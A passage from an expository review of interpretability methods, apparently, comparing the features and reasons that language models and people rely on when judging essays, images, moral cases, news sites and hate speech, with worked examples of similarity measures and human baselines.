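- Clarity adds 20 − 10 = 10 points if it comes first and 70 − 30 = 40 if it comes second, for an average of 25.

The values sum to 60, as they should. With 20 features there are over a million combinations, so programs sample a few random orders. Even that takes many calls to a language model. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) estimates that explaining one loan application with 21 features takes about 440 calls, using only four random orders. Someone also has to choose what replaces a missing feature, and that choice changes the values.

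*Attention weights* resemble an importance profile but do not reliably show what a model relied on. Most language models process text in layers, and each layer updates the representation of a word by mixing in information from other words. The attention weights are the proportions of this mix and sum to one. They describe only one step among many, and the information mixed in at that step may have no effect on the answer.

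Brandl and colleagues compared attention with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides the output score among the parts of each earlier layer until it reaches the words, keeping the total constant. The task was again to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Relevance propagation scored about 0.67 to 0.96 at picking out the answer words, while attention mostly scored below 0.65 on the same models. Since the models had to point to those words, a method that gives them little importance is probably missing part of what the models relied on.

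### Checking one method against another

Researchers usually test whether an attribution is faithful with a *deletion test* or a *keeping test*. In a deletion test, they remove the highest-scoring features and see whether the model's answer changes. In a keeping test, they keep only those features and see whether the answer stays the same.

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues applied a keeping test to two attribution methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, on one image classifier. The regions Grad-CAM selected were good enough to classify indoor scenes and landscapes but not single objects, and the reverse was true of XRAI. The pattern was similar whether the classifier or a group of people tried to name the scene from the selected regions. So neither method is better overall, and a finding that the classifier "looks at" different areas than people do could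 depend on which method the researcher chose.

Deleting part of a text and keeping only that part can each fail to show that the part matters. Suppose a model passes essays that have either a sound argument or clear writing. If an essay has both, deleting the argument changes nothing, although the argument alone would have been enough. If the model instead requires both, keeping only the argument produces a fail, although the argument was essential. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, adds that a text with words missing is unlike anything the model has learned from, so its answer may change because of the gaps themselves.

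An explanation can also pass a faithfulness test without being faithful. According to Müller, Thoß and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that maps of human eye movements were more faithful to an image classifier than four attribution methods were. The people were not reporting on the classifier. Perhaps it relied on the same areas they did, or perhaps those areas contain enough information for a right answer, regardless of what the classifier uses when it sees the whole image.

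Many researchers avoid the problem by checking attributions against human rationales, but this measures how plausible the attributions look to people. Mihaila ran 13 existing methods on BERT, the language model from the earlier gender-stereotype example. On hate speech, the best method scored 0.396 out of 1 for agreement with human highlights. Mihaila also trained a small added network to turn BERT's attention weights into human-like rationales, and it scored 0.473. BERT itself did not change, so the higher score does not reflect a change in what drove its answers.

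### Asking the model

Researchers can also ask a language model for its reasons. AlMarri and colleagues did this in December 2025 with four small open models that predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licenses from tables of financial data. For each column, they asked the model whether its impact on the classification would be positive, neutral or negative, then compared the reply with the direction of the column's Shapley values over 250 cases. The replies matched for 25% to 50% of columns, depending on the model, and for 29% to 57% when the model also had to give a brief explanation. Guessing would match a third of the time. Two of the models got the direction wrong for the column that mattered most to their bankruptcy predictions.

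This is weaker evidence against self-explanation than it seems. The models saw only a column's name, not a case to classify, so they were describing the feature in general. A "positive impact on the classification task" could also mean that the column is useful. And the models were poor classifiers, scoring 0.53 to 0.64 on average where 0.5 is chance, so they may have had little consistent reasoning to report.

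Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a fairer test using the regression method. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random weights for the attributes involved in one kind of choice, such as ceiling height and four other attributes for choosing between condos. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of the characters' choices without showing it the weights. A regression on the model's new choices recovered weights close to the intended ones (a correlation of 0.84). When the researchers asked the model in a separate conversation how heavily it was weighing each attribute, its answers correlated 0.54 with the weights in its choices. The correlation rose to 0.74 after they trained it on correct reports about other characters. It was only 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which had not learned the characters' preferences, so common sense about condos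 can't explain the result.

That comparison with the original model matters because a plausible account can be produced without knowing the real reasons. Wang argues this about language models that explain human decisions. Such a model may predict a choice correctly and give a convincing rationale, but so could a system that predicts the choice and then invents a rationale for it. Wang would therefore accept that a model has explained a decision only if the evidence rules out this possibility, for example by comparing its account with rationales that another system wrote after being told the choice. The observers in the study by Morris and colleagues provide a similar comparison for people's accounts of themselves.

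### Comparing like with like

Most comparisons of people with models use one method for the person and another for the model, so a low match can come from the difference in methods alone. This could happen even if the model were an exact copy of the teacher. Both would weight argument at 0.6, clarity at 0.3 and length at 0.1, so an essay with 0.1 for argument, 0.5 for clarity and 1.5 for length would score 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.36, a pass. If asked what earned the pass, a perfectly self-aware teacher would assign 0.17 to argument and 0.42 each to clarity and length. The copy's gradients, which measure how much the score changes with each feature, would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The two profiles would look very different even though the teacher and the model grade the essay in the same way.

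Müller, Thoß and colleagues list three other possible reasons for a low match: the model uses unsuitable evidence, the attribution method misrepresents what the model uses, or people are wrong about what matters. The similarity score can't show which reason applies. A blank area also means different things on different maps. On a gaze map, it may be an area the person never looked at closely. On a map of an image classifier, it is an area the network processed as thoroughly as the rest but that didn't contribute to the answer.

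The French press excerpts show that format alone can affect how similar the models' explanations look to people's. Bogaert and colleagues trained 100 copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, and used relevance propagation to score every word in ten excerpts. Readers marked fewer and longer stretches of text, while the words the models scored as important were scattered. Some of that difference probably comes from highlighting, since marking a phrase also marks the small words inside it. To make the two formats comparable, the researchers converted the models' scores into the same colors, and in one version gave each color to as many words as the readers had. This made the models' maps more similar to the human ones, though the models' answers and reasons had not changed.

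Other differences are harder to explain by format. The readers agreed with one another more about opinion pieces, while the models agreed more about news. Even the copies often differed on which single word mattered most, so one model's map is weak evidence of how models of that kind process text.

Regression on the same cases is the fairest way to compare a person with a model, because both see the same features and give the same kind of answer, and the same formula is fitted to their answers. Bubbles offers a similar advantage for images. But regression describes only the average over many cases, and it is impractical for raw text or pixels unless someone first decides what the features are, so the other methods are still useful.

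| Question | For a person | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| What reasons does the decider give? | Highlights, rankings, stated weights | Self-explanation |
| Where did the decider look for information? | Gaze | No close equivalent |
| Which parts are enough for a right answer? | Bubbles | Bubbles, keeping test |
| What did each feature add to this one answer? | Highlights, as a rough guide | Occlusion, Shapley values, relevance propagation |
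| What would a small change do? | Paired cases that differ in one feature | Paired cases, input gradients |
| How much does each feature count across many cases? | Policy capturing, conjoint analysis | The same regression |

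## How is the difference between two importance profiles measured?

Researchers compare importance profiles with several measures, and the result can depend on which one they use. In the essay example, the teacher weights argument, clarity and length at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the model weights them at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. By some measures these profiles are about half alike, and by one they are exact opposites.

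| Measure | Calculation | Result | If identical | If as different as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.21 / 0.46 | 0.46 | 1 | 0 |
| Spearman rank correlation | Ranks 1, 2, 3 against 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Overlap of the top two features | 1 feature on both lists / 3 on either | 1/3 | 1 | 0 (1/3 with only three features) |
| Mean absolute deviation | (0.5 + 0 + 0.5) / 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
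| Total variation | (0.5 + 0 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence | 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) | 0.90 nats | 0 | Infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Average KL divergence of the two profiles from their midpoint (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) | 0.20 nats | 0 | 0.69 nats |

### What each measure shows

*Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, and it is high when the same features have most of the weight in both. Importance scores are never negative, so even poorly matched profiles can have a fairly high cosine, and a value of 0.46 is weaker agreement than it may sound. For example, a decider that gave every feature a weight of one-third would score 0.85 against the teacher.

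*Spearman rank correlation* compares only the order of the features. It would also be −1 if one teacher gave three features weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 and another gave them 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35, although the two would disagree on only about 2% of essays even if the features were uncorrelated. Exact ties cause a similar problem, because the result depends on how the software ranks tied features.

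*Top-feature overlap* shows whether two deciders have the same main reasons. In interviews reported in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 data scientists called the top features the most critical information in an explanation. Krishna and colleagues divide the number of shared features by the length of the list, which gives 1/2 for the essays instead of 1/3. The length of the list affects the result even more, since the overlap is 0 for the top feature alone and 1 for all three features. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also uses pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that both profiles put in the same order, which is 0 for the essays.

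*Mean absolute deviation* is the average gap between the two profiles per feature. *Total variation* is the share of importance that would have to move to other features to make the profiles identical. For the essays, half of the importance would have to move from argument to length.

*KL divergence* measures how poorly one profile substitutes for another. It usually changes when the two profiles are swapped, and stays at 0.90 here only because the essay profiles mirror each other. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is the same in both directions and has an upper limit. Muscato, Chen and colleagues chose it over KL divergence for those reasons in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), when they compared a model's probabilities with the spread of people's labels.

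### Zeros, signs and neighbors

KL divergence is infinite when a model gives no weight to a feature that the teacher uses. Suppose a second model weights argument at 0.65, clarity at 0.35 and length at zero. Its total variation from the teacher is only 0.1, but its KL divergence is infinite. Software avoids this by adding a small constant to the scores, but the constant then largely determines the result. A constant of 0.001 gives a divergence of about 0.37. The default in one common program, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, gives 3.3, which makes the second model seem much further from the teacher than the first.

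Measures can disagree on real data too. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, tested eight measures on the gaze of 39 people looking at photographs. By KL divergence, one person's gaze map was a worse guide to where the others looked (6.19) than a map that gave every pixel the same value (2.09), because one person doesn't look at most of a photograph. By correlation, the person's map was far better (0.53 against 0).

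Adding irrelevant features can also change the result. If the essays had 97 more features that neither decider used, the mean absolute deviation would fall from 0.33 to 0.01, and the Spearman correlation would rise from −1 to above 0.99 because both deciders would rank the same three features above all the others. Cosine similarity and total variation would stay the same. In the study that included the toll-booth case, Machidon and colleagues used mean absolute deviation both for questions with ten possible grounds and for questions with four. The same shift in weight produces a deviation 2.5 times as large with four grounds as with ten, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

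Profiles that sum to one usually leave out the sign of each weight. A model with weights of −0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 treats a strong argument as a mark against an essay, but without the minus sign it would match the teacher perfectly on all seven measures. With the sign, the cosine between the model's profile and the teacher's is −0.57. One data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues had seen two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted toward the denial or against it.

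None of the seven measures accounts for how closely related two features are. If a person relies on one pixel and a model on the pixel beside it, their total variation is 1, just as it would be for pixels at opposite corners. It is also 1 if a doctor relies on the Celsius column and a model on the Fahrenheit one. *Earth mover's distance* addresses this by multiplying the importance that has to move by the distance it moves. That distance is obvious for pixels, but someone has to define it for essay features. Bylinskii and colleagues found that hedging can improve a map's score on this measure. If people look at two separate places, a map that highlights the empty space between them can score better than one that gets a single place right.

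People's highlights need different treatment because people either mark a word or don't, while a model gives every word a score. One approach keeps only the model's highest-scoring words, then divides the number of words in both this set and the person's highlights by the number in either. A common version counts a case as a match only if this overlap is at least 0.5, so a model with an overlap of 0.49 on every case would score zero. Another approach ranks all the words by the model's scores and measures how consistently the marked words rank highest (the area under the precision-recall curve). *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses this as its main measure because people mark few words.

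These approaches can rank the same models in opposite orders. Muscato and colleagues tested two hate-speech classifiers trained on different versions of people's highlights, and both were right about 70% of the time. One scored 0.14 on overlap and 0.75 on ranking, while the other scored 0.50 and 0.24. A claim that one model's reasons are closer to people's therefore needs support from more than one measure.

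Total variation is a sensible default for most profiles. It is easy to interpret, works when some values are zero, and is unaffected by features that nobody uses. It works less well on sparse gaze maps, where a blob at the center of the photograph overlapped more with people's gaze (0.45) than one person's map did (0.38).

### Direction and size

Two deciders can rely on the same features to very different degrees. Suppose a colleague of the teacher uses weights of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The cosine between their weights and the teacher's is 1, because the proportions are identical. But an essay two standard deviations above average on every feature gets a mark of 2 from the teacher and 0.2 from the colleague.

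*Root-mean-square error* captures this difference in size. It is the square root of the average squared gap between the weights:

- Teacher and colleague: √((0.54² + 0.27² + 0.09²) / 3) = 0.35
- Teacher and model: √((0.5² + 0² + 0.5²) / 3) = 0.41

The two errors are similar, but the colleague's profile differs from the teacher's only in size, while the model's differs only in direction. Reporting the cosine alongside the error distinguishes these two kinds of difference.

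With a pass mark of zero, the difference in size doesn't affect the labels. If the school raised the pass mark to 0.5, the colleague would fail nearly everyone. Size also matters if marks vary randomly from day to day, because the same random variation would change far more of the colleague's decisions.

Differences in size can be measured only from the original weights, because scaling each profile's weights to sum to one makes the colleague's profile identical to the teacher's. The weights must also come from the same attribution method. Of the 25 data scientists in the interviews, 24 said that raw importance values from different methods are not directly comparable.

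### Averages and single cases

Two deciders can have the same average profile and still differ on every case. Suppose the teacher's profile on one essay is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the model's is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the two profiles are swapped on a second essay. Both deciders average 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, so the distance between their average profiles is zero, even though the distance between their profiles on each essay averages 0.5.

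The reverse is also possible. Suppose the importance that teachers give to length varies from 0 to 0.2 across essays and averages 0.1, while the importance the model gives it is always 0.15. The model would not look unusual on any single essay, but the average difference of 0.05 would be clear over hundreds of essays, and it would matter if students started padding their work.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, found a similar pattern among people. Four annotators judged how pairs of sentences were related and explained each judgment. A program that tried to identify the annotator from the label and explanation was right 57% of the time with one judgment and 96% of the time with an average of 50. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The results show that consistent personal differences can be harder to detect in a single judgment than across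 many. They don't show that the annotators weighed evidence differently, because the program could use writing style as well as reasons.

A comparison should report both the average distance per case and the distance between the averages. Machidon and colleagues similarly compared average profiles and also measured overlap on individual acts. Of all the moral principles cited by two people judging the same everyday act, 42% were cited by both, compared with 35% for a person and a model.

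### Comparing a distance with the right baselines

A sound comparison includes only cases with matching labels, since people who give different answers will naturally give different reasons. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) had people from six demographic groups label short texts and highlight the evidence for their labels. The researchers compared the highlights only where all six groups had chosen the same label, which left 209 of 480 texts in one dataset and 161 of 500 in another. The remaining texts are probably easier than average, so the results may not apply to difficult ones.

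The next step is to compute the distance for each remaining case and compare it with the *human ceiling*, which is how closely people's profiles match one another. Muscato and colleagues report that agreement between people's highlights of hate speech was only 0.49 in an English dataset and 0.62 in a Portuguese one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. So it would be unreasonable to expect a model to match each person perfectly. Combining the highlights by majority vote hides this variation, and it leaves no words at all if three people each mark a different one.

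The simplest way to calculate the ceiling is to compare each person with the rest of the group. Bylinskii and colleagues also estimated how well an unlimited number of people would predict one another's gaze, by comparing groups of 1 to 19 people with other groups of the same size and extending the trend. One person's map correlated 0.53 with everyone else's, while the estimate for an unlimited group was 1. A model scoring 0.75 would predict the group better than a typical person does but still miss much of what people have in common.

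The ceiling is misleading if the model and the held-out person are tested differently. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined language models that rate programmers' work in place of people. On 200 commit messages (notes that describe a change to a program) whose quality people disagreed about, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while individual people's agreement with one another was 0.40. This comparison gave GPT-4 an advantage, because a median is steadier than any individual rating and therefore easier to agree with. When each person was compared with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

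Selecting disputed cases can also create an apparent advantage for the model. On code summaries that three people had all rated differently, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43. He and colleagues then put a person in the model's place and selected summaries on which the other two people disagreed. That person beat the baseline by a similar margin, 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for another. Selecting cases on which raters disagree lowers their agreement, so anyone whose ratings weren't used in the selection looks better by comparison.

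A comparison also needs a lower baseline, because two profiles can be similar for reasons unrelated to the case. Gaze maps from two different photos have a correlation of about 0.20, since people tend to look toward the center of any photo. Researchers can find this baseline by pairing each human profile with the model's profile for another case. With only one profile per decider, as in the essay example, they can shuffle the features instead. Assigning the model's three weights to the features in every possible order gives an average total variation distance of 0.33 from the teacher's profile. The actual distance is 0.5, so the two profiles are less alike than expected by chance, although 0.5 on its own could be read as meaning they are half alike.

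Chen and colleagues used a different kind of shuffle to test whether annotators had stable habits. They kept the four explanations of each case together but randomly reassigned the annotators' names, repeating this 5,000 times. The real differences between annotators were larger than would be expected from the shuffled data. The same test would work for comparing a model with a group of people.

Finally, the average distance should be reported with a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws cases at random with replacement, recalculates the average distance, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the average varies. Related cases should be drawn together. For example, 16 essays on the same question provide less evidence than 16 unrelated essays, so the bootstrap should draw questions and include all the essays for each one drawn.

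### The choice of human panel

How closely a model matches people can depend almost entirely on which people researchers ask. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Across the four qualities, a language model's ratings correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

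The crowdworkers agreed well among themselves, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. One crowdworker's ratings correlated 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did, and larger versions of the model did no better than smaller ones. The two panels seem to have judged different things. The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', which depended more on the article being summarized.

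The human ceiling doesn't reveal this problem. The highest correlation that even a perfect judge could expect with a panel's average is the square root of the panel's reliability, which depends on how well its members agree:

reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two individual raters. For coherence, r was 0.559 among the experts and 0.493 among the crowdworkers, which gives reliabilities of 0.79 for three experts and 0.83 for five crowdworkers, with ceilings of 0.89 and 0.91. Both panels seem reliable, but the model reaches 64% of one ceiling and 3% of the other.

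Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. They rated the summaries twice and saw one another's scores before the second round, which could explain part of the difference between the panels. These were also quality ratings, not importance profiles, but importance profiles depend on the panel too, so a human ceiling is meaningful only for the kind of people who supplied it. Jakobsen and colleagues found that models' highlights generally matched those of older and white annotators best, even on texts that every group had labeled alike. The average match was 0.29, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.05.

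### Scaling a score to the human ceiling

The two baselines can be combined into one scale, where 0 is the shuffled baseline and 1 is the human ceiling:

scaled score = (shuffled distance − model's distance) / (shuffled distance − human distance)

If two teachers typically differed by a total variation of 0.15, the essay model would score (0.33 − 0.5) / (0.33 − 0.15), or about −0.9. The score is negative because the model is further from the teacher than expected by chance.

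He and colleagues developed a more elaborate version for ratings, *Human-Ceiling Agreement*, which gives more weight to cases on which people agree. It uses three quantities for each case: the average gap between two people's ratings (C), the average gap between the model's rating and a person's (D), and the gap to expect from a random scorer who uses each rating as often as people do overall (R). The weight of a case is w = R − C, or zero if people are further apart than random scoring would be. Then

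Human-Ceiling Agreement = sum of w × (R − D) / sum of w × (R − C)

He and colleagues illustrate this with three cases on a five-point scale, assuming that people use all five ratings equally often overall. The model gives each of the first two cases a 4.

| People's ratings | C | R | Weight | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Irrelevant |

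The score is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60, so the model is 60% of the way from random scoring to human agreement. The third case does not affect the score because its ratings are too scattered to distinguish a good judge from a bad one.

A model could score above 1 without judging better than people, just by always giving a typical answer. In the second case, the model's average gap of 0.33 is half the gap between two people because it chose the most common rating. The scale is also unreliable when people barely agree. On a test of code readability, human agreement was so close to random scoring that several models scored near or above 1, with wide intervals.

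The formula would work for importance profiles if it used total variation instead of the gap between ratings, and a profile from another case instead of the random scorer. But down-weighting disputed cases would remove some of the most interesting ones, where people reach the same answer for different reasons.

### Right answers on unexpected evidence

A single score can't show which right answers rest on evidence that people would not have used. An early method for finding them is *Shared Interest*, which Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, designed for images and text. It compares the region that an attribution method highlights for a model with the region that a person has marked. Besides the overlap between them, it measures how much of the human region the model used and how much of the model's region lies inside the human one. Combining these measures with whether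 the prediction was right gives eight categories:

| Model's region compared with the human region | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Only part of it | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| All of it, plus surroundings | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Little or no overlap | Sufficient context | Distractor |

The "sufficient context" category contains correct classifications based on unexpected evidence. In one case, a classifier correctly recognized a snowmobile, but the highlighted region was the rider's helmet. This is a success if only accuracy is measured, and it would be hard to notice in an overlap score averaged over thousands of images.

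Boggust and colleagues showed the categories to a dermatologist who was assessing a skin-cancer classifier with 82% accuracy. The dermatologist began to trust the classifier after seeing cases in which it had relied on the lesion itself, but concluded "I would discard the model" after seeing the sufficient-context category. That category contained many harmless lesions that the classifier had apparently recognized from other objects in the photograph, and those objects appeared only in pictures of harmless lesions.

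In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan extended the approach to whole datasets. They added a colored square to the corner of images of handwritten digits and trained two classifiers, one on images where the color matched the digit and one on images where the color was random. When the colors matched, the classifiers were right 99.6% and 98.1% of the time, respectively. But the most important pixel lay on the digit in 4.8% of images for the first classifier, compared with 69.9% for the second. When the researchers randomized the colors, the first classifier's accuracy fell to 46%, which confirmed that it had relied on the square.

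A low overlap does not by itself mean that a model used the wrong evidence, since even the classifier that used the digits had an average overlap of only 0.29 with them. The human region can also be inaccurate. Many of the regions in Boggust and colleagues' image tests were boxes around the object, which include background and leave out context that a person might have used. In a set of beer reviews, a researcher found that some sufficient-context cases arose because the annotators had missed relevant sentences.

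## What do language models and people rely on when their judgments agree?

Language models and people who reach the same judgment often give different reasons for it. It is much less clear whether different features drive their answers. Researchers have compared stated reasons on cases where the answers mostly match, but those reasons may not be what produced the answers. Researchers have also inferred how much weight each feature carries, but mostly where the answers differ or where there is no class to agree on. Most of the evidence comes from six studies published in 2025 and 2026, on moral cases, news sites, hate speech and time use.

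### Reasons for moral judgments

The study with the toll-booth case comes closest to a direct test. Machidon and colleagues took 500 short cases, 100 from each of five areas, from ETHICS, a standard collection of moral questions. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, and so did seven models. Three were what the study calls frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), and four were smaller models that anyone can download. In three of the areas, people and models also chose their reasons from fixed lists.

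The frontier models matched the majority of people on 88% to 89% of cases. The models' reasons differed most from people's in cases about duties, where one person mentions a duty and another gives an excuse. People most often called the excuse irrelevant (37.9% of their choices), while the frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). When people named a principle in these cases, they most often named keeping promises. The models named that principle much less often and favored harm, respect and justice.

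The differences were smaller for everyday acts. Harm was the most common principle for both, accounting for 41.3% of people's mentions and 34.7% of the frontier models'. Respect came up more often among the models (25.7% against 18.4%).

In the third area, what people deserve, some of the difference in reasons comes from different verdicts. For example, a truck seller claims to deserve a customer's recommendation for selling him a nice truck. All three people found the claim reasonable and chose "deserved" as their reason, while the frontier models found it unreasonable.

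Differing verdicts could explain part of the gap in the duty cases too, because the reported percentages seem to cover all cases, but they can't explain all of it. The frontier models matched the majority on 88% to 94% of duty cases. Even if they chose "morally wrong" in every case where they didn't match, they must have chosen it in at least 51% of the cases where they did. "Morally wrong" made up at most 37.9% of people's choices overall, so people can't have chosen it more than about 43% of the time in those same cases. That leaves a gap of at least 8 percentage points, and the real gap is probably larger.

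The gap looks smaller when compared with how much people disagree with each other. The first two rows of this table show the share of cited principles that both judges chose, and the last two show the share of cases where both chose the same reason.

| Reasons compared | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday acts | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
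| Principles, duties | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why a claim is or isn't deserved | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

A person and a model agree on reasons 83% to 89% as much as two people do. The last column includes the smaller models, so the figures for frontier models alone could be higher or lower. There is also no baseline for chance agreement, so it is hard to say how good a score of 0.235 is.

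Still, the second column supports Machidon and colleagues' view that the models differ from people systematically. Frontier models from three companies gave much more consistent reasons than people did, but they matched individual people slightly worse than people matched one another. If the models were consistently giving the most typical human reasons, they should have matched people better, as a median rating does. The lower match suggests that the models share a somewhat different set of reasons.

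The models may also have understood the options differently than people did. In another duty case, one person asks whether the other isn't supposed to walk the dog soon, and the reply is "No because I walked him yesterday." All three people rejected this excuse as irrelevant. Several models rejected it too but chose "morally wrong". Machidon and colleagues think the models were turning a weak excuse into a moral failing. But having walked the dog yesterday doesn't seem immoral, so the models may have used "morally wrong" to mean "a bad excuse". Rewording the options would be an easy way to check.

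Label agreement also poorly predicted which models give humanlike reasons. Claude and Gemini matched the majority almost equally often (88.9% and 88.7%), but Gemini's mix of reasons differed considerably more from people's than Claude's did.

### The same values in a narrower range

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) used longer and messier cases. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 51,776 judgments that other users explained in their own words. They had a model rewrite the dilemmas to make them harder to recognize from training data, then asked ten models for as many judgments of each dilemma as people had given.

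The models' verdicts were close to people's when people nearly all agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, models and people differed by about 30 percentage points in how often they judged the behavior acceptable, even when the models' judgments came from a mixed panel. The models often gave the same verdict repeatedly where people were split.

Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 kinds. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the models relied on them far more heavily. The models' top ten made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

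The models' explanations drew on a narrower range of values than people's, even on dilemmas where people nearly all agreed, which is also where the models' verdicts matched people's. This is further evidence that models and people can give the same answer but state different reasons. But some of the difference comes from comparing many people with a single model. Each dilemma had explanations from about 32 people on average, while each model explained its own verdict repeatedly. One person who did that would probably keep returning to the same few values too.

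The researchers also tried changing the values by giving the models a few to consider before each judgment. They drew these values at random, weighted by how often people mention them in dilemmas on that topic, and didn't reveal the human verdict. The average gap between the models' verdicts and people's fell from 22 to 8 percentage points, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas.

Random values probably did not help just by making the verdicts more varied, and so more like those of a divided crowd, because there was no improvement when the researchers drew from six broad moral categories in the same way. The experiment shows that values can change a model's verdict when somebody supplies them, but not whether the values a model cites unprompted also drive its verdicts.

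### Judging whether news sites are reliable

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared models with experts and then with ordinary people in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*. They first gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites by fixed editorial standards, had already classified each site as reliable or unreliable. The models recognized 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, and two models labeled about a third of those unreliable.

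The models did nearly as well with only a site's web address as with the page. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, was 0.78 with the address and 0.86 with the page, while GPT-4o mini's was 0.77 and 0.79. The models can evidently judge many sites from what they learned about those sites in training, as people do when they recognize a newspaper's name.

The models may still have used the page when they had it. A site's name and its content often support the same verdict, so either may be enough to reach it, just as either argument or length was enough to grade most essays when the two were strongly correlated. Showing a model one site's page under another site's address would test how much it relies on each.

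The models also listed keywords to justify their verdicts. For unreliable sites these included "misinformation" and "conspiracy", and the words they picked out from the homepages included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Loru and colleagues conclude that models "may rely on lexical associations and statistical priors rather than contextual reasoning". That is, a model may be reacting to words that tend to appear on unreliable sites, or to what it already associates with a site, without evaluating what the page says. An earlier version of the paper, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), stated this as fact. The hedged wording in the published version is better, because the keywords are the models' own explanations of their verdicts and may not be what drove them.

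The models' errors are stronger evidence. They rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable sites in the center or on the left. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so the models learned to associate similar language with unreliability. If so, the models were using a shortcut that fails on sites that use such language but report accurately.

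For the comparison with ordinary people, 50 Italian adults and a group of software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. They picked and ranked five of six criteria for judging a news site. They then looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, rated the site on each criterion and decided whether it was reliable.

The model and the people both put factual accuracy first. After that, the model favored ownership transparency, meaning how clearly a site states who owns and funds it. People rarely chose this criterion and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

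The answers often differed too, so these differences are not a case of the same answer for different reasons. Among the 27 Italian sites in the comparison, the model rejected 77% of those that people called reliable. People's verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The models thus agreed with the experts but had different criteria from a separate group of people. Ownership transparency is one of NewsGuard's criteria, so the model's criteria may be closer to the experts'.

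The rankings are also weak evidence of what drove people's or the model's verdicts, since both ranked the criteria before looking at the sites. Each person then rated six sites on the chosen criteria and gave a verdict on each. A regression of these roughly 300 verdicts on the ratings could show which criteria people actually relied on.

### Inferring moral weights from hate-speech ratings

In *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, Chun (2026) inferred how much weight people and models give to different moral dimensions from their ratings, without asking for reasons. People and 40 models rated how harmful each of 3,032 social-media comments was toward a group. Chun used software to score the meaning of each comment on six moral dimensions, such as fairness and purity, then estimated how strongly each dimension predicted people's and each model's ratings for each of 50 categories of target.

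This gives two sets of six weights per category, which can differ in direction, strength or both. Chun's direction score is (1 + cosine) / 2, so it is 1 when the weights have the same proportions, 0.5 when they are unrelated and 0 when they are opposite. The root-mean-square error measures the difference in strength.

Of the 13 models that looked well aligned in their median category, with a similar direction and a small error, 12 had at least one category in which the error was small but the direction was wrong. GPT-5-mini was the only exception. The other five commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4, failed in this way mostly in categories related to politics.

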